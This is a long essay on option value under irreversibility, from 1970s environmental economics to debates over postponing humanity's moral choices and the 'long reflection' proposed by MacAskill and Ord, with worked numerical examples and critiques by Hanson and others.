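How long people should postpone a decision depends on the value of keeping the option open. Economists worked out how to calculate that value in the 1970s, when they asked whether governments should build on land they could never restore.

### The forest and the highway

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a plan for a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed the choice between developing land and preserving it. A government can postpone a road and still build it later, but it cannot bring back an old forest that the road has destroyed.

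Suppose the road is worth 60. The forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on how much later Parisians care about it. Its average value is 50, so planners who go by averages will build the road. If they wait until they know how much people care, they will keep the forest if it is worth 100 and build the road if the forest is worth nothing. The average is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, so the chance to wait is worth 20. If the harm from traffic jams during the delay would be greater than 20, they should build the road now.

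Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the theory in a form that amounts to

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

Here P is the later value of preserving the land, D is the later value of developing it, and E stands for expected value. E[max(P, D)] is the average value if planners pick the better option in each case, while max(E[P], E[D]) is the value of the option with the higher average. The first is never smaller than the second, because planners who wait can still do whatever they would have done at the start.

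Planners don't have to dislike risk for an open option to be worth having. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 100. Fisher admitted that generations of analysts, himself included, had used the averages anyway.

In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions that must hold for an open option to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the planners already knew that the forest was worth 50, or would never find out what it was worth, they would gain nothing by waiting. If they could regrow the forest in a week, they could build the road at once and change their minds later.

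Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. But people may learn some things only by trying them. Bostrom thought this might be true of enhanced ways of living. A society that forbade all such experiments could learn nothing more about these things, however long it waited.

The planners in this example are unsure what future people will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason for conservation. The same calculation applies to uncertainty about what is good, although that is a different kind of uncertainty.

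### Two uses of the future

Suppose humanity has to choose permanently between two plans for the reachable galaxies. Under plan A, it fills them with as many happy people as possible. Under plan B, it leaves most of them untouched and builds a smaller civilization of great depth and beauty. People think there is a 60 percent chance that A is the right plan. The right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one 10.

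Committing to A now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. If people wait, they have a 50 percent chance of learning which plan is right. If they learn it, they get 100, and if they don't, they choose A, which is still worth 64. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 64 = 82.

Waiting is worthwhile if it loses less than 18/82, or about 22 percent, of the future's value. If the only loss is time, a pause of 10,000 years is far below this threshold, since it uses up 0.001 percent of a billion-year future. But if humanity faces a background risk of one in 10,000 per year, the same pause would reduce its prospects by 63 percent, well above the threshold.

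The highest acceptable cost depends on how unsure people are and how likely they are to learn:

| Present confidence in A | Value of committing now | Highest acceptable cost with a 10% chance of learning | With a 50% chance | With certainty of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64 | 5.3% | 22% | 36% |
| 80% | 82 | 2.1% | 9.9% | 18% |
| 95% | 95.5 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

People who are 95 percent sure of A have little to gain from waiting. They may be too sure, as people with mistaken moral views often are.

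The example also assumes that people either learn the truth or learn nothing, but moral inquiry is more likely to produce a verdict that may be wrong. If the verdict is right 70 percent of the time, people who follow it can expect a value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, and waiting is worthwhile if it loses no more than about 12 percent of that value. If the verdict is right only 60 percent of the time, following it gains them nothing, because they already had a 60 percent chance of being right.

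MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, find the same pattern in a more realistic case. The head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can pay for malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or for a campaign to get hens out of cages. She is 99 percent sure that the hens' conditions have no moral importance, but if they do matter, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million years of healthy human life. They calculate that she should pay up to $3.7 million to learn for certain whether the conditions matter. The figure falls to $2.3 million if the weight of philosophical argument is right 90 percent of the time, and to about $300,000 if it is right 75 percent of the time. At 70 percent she should pay nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

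Nobody knows how reliable moral philosophy is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest looking at how often study has changed people's minds for good reasons. This is a rough guide at best, since people who often change their minds may just be too easily impressed by the latest argument.

### Deciders who do not care

Information is worth nothing to someone who will not act on it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate this with an ice-cream seller who can rent a stall by the beach for $10. He will take in $50 if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, and the chance of rain is 50 percent. A perfect forecast is worth $5 to him, because half the time it would save him the $10 rent. But if he is too lazy to rent the stall in any weather, the forecast is worth nothing.

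The people who end a long wait may be worse than lazy. Let r be the chance that they choose the wrong plan whatever they have learned, perhaps because it makes them rich. The expected value of waiting is then

82 × (1 − r) + 10 × r = 82 − 72r.

Waiting is worth more than 64 only if r is below 25 percent, even before counting losses from other sources during the wait. If r is 10 percent, waiting is worth 74.8, and the largest acceptable loss from those other sources falls from 22 percent to about 14 percent.

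The threshold is much lower if bad deciders could do something worse than choose the wrong plan. Suppose they would create so much suffering that the future had a value of −100. Then r would have to be below about 10 percent for waiting to be better than committing.

### The option to stop

Some people doubt that humanity's future will be good. They may expect settlers to take factory farms to other planets, or think that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. Option value seems to give even these people a reason to help prevent extinction, because extinction is permanent, while a surviving humanity that later concludes its future will be bad can still choose to die out. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity survives, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", or, more realistically, of greatly reducing the population. Siebe Rozendal quotes the passage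 in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a 2019 master's thesis.

*Moral Uncertainty* indirectly supports this reasoning, because MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think humanity's greatest priority may be to work out what matters most. If they are right, it is also important that somebody is around to find the answer and use it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine the narrower option of deciding later not to settle space. They expect future people to know more about the universe and to have more time and better tools for moral reflection. Leaving the decision to them can make sense even if you share only some of their values. Suppose you care only about beauty, and your descendants will care equally about beauty, knowledge and pleasure. If they are ten times as good as you at achieving their aims,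 they will produce about three times as much beauty as you would.

But later people would need more than knowledge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that they must also have good enough values, be unselfish enough to give up the wealth of other star systems, and be coordinated enough that no group sets out anyway. A little progress on each is no use if they fall short on any one.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the result with invented values for a future in which humanity settles space:

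| Correct moral view | People in charge do not care about morality | People in charge have good values |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Suppose people can decide not to settle space. Those with good values will use this option if they discover that preventing suffering matters most, which changes −10 to 0. Those who don't care about morality will settle space regardless. The average rises only to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5 and the future is still bad in expectation. If people in all three bad cases would reliably choose not to settle, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75, more than eleven times as much.

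Winston Oswald-Drummond's main argument in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* is that people in a terrible future are very unlikely to be able and willing to reflect carefully and agree to end it. If they were, it would be hard to explain how their world had become so terrible. Rozendal sorts the possibilities by whether later people can change course and whether they want to. The option has value only if both are true, and such people would seldom have a bad future to escape from.

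The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, adds that most future suffering is more likely to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people can stop them than from a plan that people adopt after years of careful thought.

This reply is strong, but its strength depends on why someone doubts the future. Suppose a woman is sure that good people will be in charge but does not know whether happiness can make up for suffering. By the figures in the table, her future is worth 45 on average without the option to stop and 50 with it. The option adds value for her, but she already had good reason to want humanity to survive. A man who is sure that the people in charge won't care about morality expects −52.5 with or without the option, so it adds nothing for him, even though he is the one the argument had to persuade.

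Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion. In their own model, where the value of the future has a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth 0.07. They still favour preventing extinction, mainly for other reasons. For example, they expect far more people to try to create happiness than misery, and they think another species might settle space if humanity did not, perhaps with worse results.

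Oswald-Drummond's post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. It does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. One reader asked for a different title because people might think the post rejects keeping options open in general, when it criticizes only the use of option value to argue against extinction. The reader was right to worry, because someone who fears a cruel future has good reason to want later people to be able to change course. Survival alone does not give them that ability.

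### Options that close while people wait

Gloor also warns that a treaty against claiming stars may become impossible if governments wait until philosophers have decided what the stars should be used for. Nobody can reach another star today, so governments would give up very little by agreeing not to claim any. In a century, some of them may have ships ready to leave and be less willing to agree.

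Anthony DiGiovanni, whose introduction to the risks of astronomical suffering Oswald-Drummond quotes, warns that settlements founded before people have reflected together may be too far apart to coordinate on any moral priority. The settlers might each have plenty of options, but humanity could no longer decide as a whole.

Individuals face the same difficulty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a student, Sophie, who can either become a lawyer and support her family or work for a charity and save strangers' lives. They calculate that it would be worth spending up to 16 years of a 40-year career on moral philosophy if that would tell her for certain how to weigh her family against strangers. But they add that she could lose career options by studying for too long, which would leave her less able to act on the answer.

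In the example with plans A and B, a chance that events impose the wrong plan during the wait has the same effect as a chance that later people choose it. Suppose each chance is 15 percent. With either danger alone, waiting would still be better than committing to A now, because 15 percent is below the 25 percent threshold. Together they give a 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28 percent chance of ending up with the wrong plan, so committing to A now would be better.

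The best reply is that people can postpone the choice of values and still take measures now to protect it. For example, they can sign the treaty about the stars now and debate for centuries what to do with them. Such measures may also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, for example when someone buys equipment that has no other use. A world police force built to enforce the treaty might be very hard to disband. But a treaty that forbids only permanent claims rules out far less than plan A or plan B would.

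### Who gets to choose

Keeping a choice open also gives someone the chance to seize it. Suppose governments agree to leave other galaxies alone for 1,000 years while people debate. In year 600, one country develops weapons that nobody can resist and imposes its own plan. The other countries' restraint has then only preserved the option for that country. Rozendal points out that even a small, ambitious group might be able to make an irreversible choice for everybody, including ending a future that was going very well. One reader of Oswald-Drummond's post called this possibility "option disvalue".

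However, the people who are strongest now would choose any early commitment, so committing early does not avoid the problem. If humanity had fixed its values permanently in 1600, kings and bishops would have done most of the choosing. The figure of 64 for committing now assumes that today's decision-makers honestly pick the plan they think is more likely to be right. If there is a 30 percent chance that they would instead impose the wrong plan for their own benefit, committing now is worth only 0.7 × 64 + 0.3 × 10 = 47.8. Waiting is then better as long as r is below about 47 percent. The risk that someone will seize power is a reason to hurry only if the people in power later are likely to be worse than those in power now.

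People who don't trust humanity even when nobody seizes power are harder to answer. Another reader of the post thought the argument from option value works best for one person who keeps her own options open, because humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what she would want. It might, for instance, accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or punish wrongdoers forever. The reader would not be reassured if beings who care only about paperclips held a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue.

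For someone with unusual values, r has to include cases in which the majority thinks carefully and still rejects her view, so it may be well above 25 percent. But she should not count every such case as a failure, because in some of them the majority will be right. If she is sure she could not be wrong, she isn't morally uncertain, and option value gives her little reason to wait.

### Four conditions

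Postponing a choice of values is worthwhile only if four conditions hold. The last column below shows what happens in the example with plans A and B if one condition fails completely while the other three hold.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | People who wait find out something that could change their choice | Waiting is worth 64, no more than committing now |
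| Motivation | The people who choose later act on what they have learned | Waiting is worth 10 |
| Control | Neither events nor a usurper settle the matter first | Waiting is worth 10 if the wrong plan wins |
| Reversibility | People can end the wait, but could not undo a commitment | If they could undo a commitment, they could start with A and switch later. If they could not end the wait, they would never get either plan |

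Waiting can be worse than committing at once even when each condition is fairly likely to hold. Suppose people have a 30 percent chance of learning the right plan, a 90 percent chance of keeping control until they choose, and a 90 percent chance of then choosing in good faith. Suppose also that failures of control or motivation lead to the wrong plan. The expected value of waiting is then about 62.5, slightly less than the value of 64 from committing to A at once.

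They could improve their prospects by waiting longer and learning more. If that raised their chance of learning the right plan to 50 percent and changed nothing else, waiting would be worth 68.3. They would gain the same amount by keeping the original wait and removing the 10 percent chance of losing control. But a longer wait would also leave more time for them to lose the choice to events or usurpers, so people in this position should secure control of it before they extend the debate.

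## How the long reflection took up the three arguments

In the long reflection, too, people first secure control of the choice and then take their time over it. William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued for it publicly between 2018 and 2020, years after most of Bostrom's reasoning had appeared in print. There is direct evidence that Bostrom's work influenced MacAskill on one point, but only a resemblance on others.

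### Five texts, 2018 to 2020

MacAskill described the long reflection in two interviews in 2018. Wiblin and Harris published the first in January. In April, Lewis (2018) posted *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an estimate of what preventing extinction is worth to people already alive. Perry (2018) published the second interview in September as *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Greaves and colleagues published their agenda in February 2019, and Ord published his book *The Precipice* in March 2020.

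| Text | Length of delay | What comes first | What has to wait | Link to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin and Harris | Tens of thousands of years | Existential or extinction risk close to zero | Moving to the stars, or building civilization in one particular way | MacAskill does not name him |
| Lewis | None | Reducing extinction risk | Nothing | Lewis points to "Astronomical Waste" |
| Perry | Perhaps a million years | Extinction risk close to zero | Anything that closes off many options | MacAskill says that astronomical waste informs his view |
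| Greaves and colleagues | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Not specified | Irreversible decisions of immense importance | They cite MacAskill and Lewis for the idea, not Bostrom |
| Ord | Centuries or more | Existential risk that is low and stays low | Any action that could lock in much of the future | His subtitle includes "existential risk", Bostrom's term |

MacAskill came to the idea through moral uncertainty, the subject of his doctorate. He argued in January that people today are probably making moral mistakes as serious as Kant's, so they should try to learn more about morality and keep humanity's options open. The long reflection was his name for the condition in which a society could best do both.

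He compared the long reflection to choosing a career. A person should think about her values before she commits to one, and Wiblin suggested spending at least a few minutes on this, or a tenth of one percent of the whole time. These are very different amounts. In a career of 80,000 hours, 48 minutes is the same share as 10,000 years out of a billion. A tenth of one percent would be 80 hours, the same share as the million years out of a billion that MacAskill suggested in September.

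MacAskill also gave a reason for patience that does not depend on counting future lives. He said that the arguments for pursuing vast amounts of value seem to apply equally to infinite amounts. People can accept this and start pursuing infinite value, or they can conclude that they know very little about what is valuable. In the second case, preventing extinction is still worthwhile because it means "buying us time to do hard work in moral philosophy".

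In September, Perry asked whether astronomical waste should affect how long humanity waits. MacAskill replied that it was "definitely informing my view", and that even a million years is very little time compared with the possible future. This exchange, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, is the clearest evidence that Bostrom's 2003 argument influenced the proposal, although Perry raised the subject. In January, MacAskill had already called 10,000 years "absolutely nothing" compared with billions, without mentioning astronomical waste.

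Greaves and colleagues cited two informal sources for the long reflection, "MacAskill 2018" and "Lewis 2018". If they meant Lewis's April post, the choice is strange, because he does not discuss the long reflection there. He begins with "Astronomical Waste" and then drops its assumption that possible future people count. By his estimate, extinction would take 32.5 years from each of 7.6 billion people, or 247 billion years of life in total, close to Bostrom's 240 billion in 2003. If a billion dollars a year could reduce the century's extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, each year of life saved would cost about $9,200 in his model. He adds that if only people alive now count, the same spending would achieve less ten years later, because some of them would have died. That is a reason to hurry with safety, but it has no bearing on a long debate afterwards.

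In Ord's three-phase plan, humanity reaches existential security, holds the long reflection and then achieves its potential. Before each bold step that might be irreversible, people need only be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aim, and they don't have to finish moral philosophy first. Ord used Bostrom's concept of existential risk, but the long reflection seems more likely to have come from MacAskill, since he and Ord were writing *Moral Uncertainty* together in 2018.

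### What each argument contributed

Maxipok gives people a reason to avoid permanent losses before they pursue anything else, and MacAskill and Ord both put safety first. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the risk that humanity will deliberately choose a dismal future, as it might with the genie's wish. The long reflection is meant to reduce that risk, so nobody can bring it close to zero beforehand. The safety phase can therefore deal only with other dangers, such as extinction, collapse and tyranny. In September MacAskill spoke only of reducing extinction risk, which avoids this circularity but leaves out tyranny.

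"Astronomical Waste" contributed the claim that delay loses relatively little value. Bostrom used it to compare safer technology with faster technology, and MacAskill used it to compare choosing values later with choosing them earlier. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a 2021 discussion on the EA Forum, connected the two uses. The commenter argued that launching a superintelligence with humanity's 2025 values could be an existential catastrophe by the standards of people who later understood value better, so a wise and capable society would be prepared to wait millennia before doing it. The commenter called the long reflection a proposal for taking Bostrom's argument seriously. This explains the logic well, but it connects the ideas in hindsight and is not evidence of how MacAskill or Ord arrived at them.

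Bostrom's argument about options gives the reason to spend the time thinking, and of the three arguments it is the closest to MacAskill's. Both men argued that present views about value may be badly wrong and that later people could do better if their choices are still open. They also listed similar improvements. MacAskill thought that higher intelligence, more knowledge, greater empathy, more time and better cooperation would be good on almost any moral view. Bostrom had listed intelligence and knowledge, coordination, technology and uncorrupted values in a 2013 paper. Both worked at Oxford, so MacAskill may well have known the paper, but his own work on moral uncertainty could have led him to the same conclusion.

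### What the proposal added

In 2013 Bostrom advised humanity to keep deliberating, which people could do without setting aside a special period for it. MacAskill and Ord proposed a separate stage of history, beginning once humanity is safe, for working out what is good. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating this for 10,000 years. Until people were confident enough of the answer, they would not settle other stars or do anything else that would commit humanity permanently.

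MacAskill also gave the long reflection a political purpose. People disagree about the ideal future, so he looked for an aim they could all support in the meantime. A socialist and a libertarian might both welcome a long and fair debate if each expects to win it. But someone who expects to lose, or who believes that God has already revealed the answer, has less reason to join.

MacAskill thought that if the debate ended without agreement, people might compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different values. In September he considered dividing it equally among ten billion people, with perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. Ord later estimated that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, which would give each person two. MacAskill expected the division to turn out fairly well, but he worried that if there is a correct moral view, many owners would miss it.

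MacAskill also thought that if people had obedient AI systems running the economy, it would be reckless to tell the systems to work out what is right and do it. He thought this even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts. He wanted AI to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgements, at least at first.

### Who would enforce the restraint?

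The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), objects that irreversible change is common. Many people's small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that society could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, nobody decided to build the modern world around the car, but it would now be ruinous to tear up the suburbs and motorways. An authority that prevented every such change for centuries would have to intrude on people's lives far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a "world government".

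Hanson also doubts that the long reflection would end. He thinks people would get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people able to carry on a joint philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

In note 28 of his 2013 paper, Bostrom had warned of a similar danger from systems that could monitor everyone. A repressive regime might keep humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, or might reach it and waste it. He also feared that governments would use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security services, which could easily increase existential risk.

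Bostrom was writing about controlling dangerous technology, whereas Hanson argues that a long reflection would require much more control than that. If both are right, the greatest drawback of a long reflection may be the risk of tyranny rather than the lost time. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of a good future without a long reflection, and that whoever enforces one has a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyrant. To offset that risk, the reflection has to raise the chance of choosing well to about 55.6 percent, since 0.9 × 55.6 is roughly 50. A rise to 50.0005 percent was enough to make up for 10,000 lost years alone, so offsetting the risk of tyranny takes an improvement about 11,000 times as large.

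Ord shared the worry about tyranny. He thought that turning the world into one big country might increase existential risk, so he preferred the "bare minimum" of binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Such rules might be enough for the safety phase, but it is less clear that they could enforce restraint during the long reflection. For example, Ord thought people should not be too quick to genetically improve human biology or to let people adopt very different biological forms. These changes would be harder to monitor than starship launches from a few known sites, because families and clinics could make them one child at a time.

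The safety phase may also require people to answer some of the hardest questions they are supposed to leave for the long reflection. Critics cited in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry argue that almost eliminating existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space colonies, world government and cognitive enhancement.

### Would people think well during a pause?

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) includes a 2022 criticism by the writer Larks, who compares the long reflection to a "Great Stagnation". The worry is that people reason worse when nothing tests their beliefs. A moral philosopher can be wrong for a lifetime without noticing, unlike an engineer whose miscalculation makes a bridge fall. If economic growth also stopped, one group could become richer only at another's expense, and moral arguments would be useful in the struggle for wealth. One of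 Hanson's readers feared that the winning ideas would be parasites, good at spreading but not necessarily true.

These are good reasons not to devote the whole world to philosophy. Competition does not reliably lead to better moral views, though, since slave economies and conquering empires have prospered for centuries. People probably learn more about morality by listening to those harmed by a practice and by seeing how others live. An isolated, unchanging society would also offer fewer chances to do that. MacAskill's version of the long reflection would not have to be poor or isolated, since he imagined it happening with far greater technological power than people have now.

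A reflection that never ended would fail even by maxipok's standard. It would be a plateau if technology stayed below maturity, and an unconsummated realization if technology reached maturity. A long reflection therefore needs a way to end that a few contented people cannot block.

### Reflection alongside ordinary life

Defenders have replied to Hanson that a long reflection does not require a static world. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter suggested that society could allow even changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as it keeps seeking the truth and forbids changes that are irreversible in principle. Another answered that if the difficulty of reversing a change doesn't matter, perhaps only extinction is irreversible.

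That answer is right about most social changes, but some steps are physically irreversible. People could in principle tear up their motorways, but nobody could recall a fleet already travelling close to the speed of light before it reached its destination galaxy. A ban on such fleets would be clear and would not interfere with ordinary life, but it would not prevent slower kinds of lock-in, such as the whole world gradually adopting a single ideology.

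Rules are also harder to maintain when they forbid something people badly want. A commenter in the same discussion argued that governments could not realistically fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then forbid everything that extends life beyond 120 for the next few millennia. The commenter thought it might be possible to delay technologies that are very expensive and have no clear benefit for those who pay for them. Settling other galaxies fits that description well, so Hanson's objection is much weaker against a ban on claiming them than against a halt to all lasting change.

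Another participant asked whether a moratorium on transformative AI would count as a long reflection if it lasted decades, until governments reached some consensus. People would still cure diseases and reduce poverty, but more slowly. The participant considered such a moratorium unthinkable at the time but thought it might become possible after AI had caused a global catastrophe. Others pointed out that Ord's version of the long reflection would take centuries, and that humanity would probably have to deal with advanced AI well before that reflection could begin.

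Some defenders accept that the long reflection might be unpleasant but say the alternatives are worse. One commenter preferred even a permanent pause to extinction or a future of enormous suffering, and noted that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very little. That suggests people could tolerate a static society, though not that they would discover much about ethics in one.

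*Beyond Maxipok* suggests that it may be better to give up the separate period of reflection altogether. Aldred finds it plausible that humanity should start expanding into space before the long reflection ends. People would then need institutions that work across light years, and he found almost nothing written about how to design them. Continuous reflection avoids stagnation and doesn't require anyone to declare the debate finished. But it offers less protection, because some settlers could make their values permanent while everyone else was still thinking.

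### The premises it still needs

Someone who accepts Bostrom's three arguments has good reason to make humanity safe early, to wait when waiting is safe and useful, and to avoid permanent commitments while unsure what is good. A society could do all of this without a long reflection, by debating its values continuously and deciding about each irreversible step when it came up. The case for a separate period of reflection also needs the premise that people will choose better if they settle the main questions before taking any of the largest steps.

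The long reflection also depends on progress in ethics being possible, as MacAskill acknowledged in January. In September he told Perry that he put about a 50 percent chance on error theory, the view that all claims about what is good or bad are false. If error theory is true, ten billion people would spend 10,000 years looking for something that does not exist. MacAskill replied that this possibility should not affect what anyone does, because the wasted time would not matter if nothing does.

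His reply does not help with subjectivism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on what she wants, or would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. MacAskill thought subjectivism less likely than objective moral facts, but did not rule it out. If it is true, something does matter, but ten billion careful thinkers might each reach a different answer. They would then have to negotiate, and might have done almost as well by negotiating after only a century of reflection.

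Finally, somebody has to enforce the restraint without becoming a tyrant, and people have to be willing to stop reflecting and act on what they have learned. Bostrom's arguments give no reason to expect either, and his note on repression is a reason to doubt the first. The danger of tyranny depends on what the restraint covers. A renewable treaty against claiming other galaxies would need only a modest authority, but a 10,000-year halt to all irreversible change would need one that could supervise almost everything people do.
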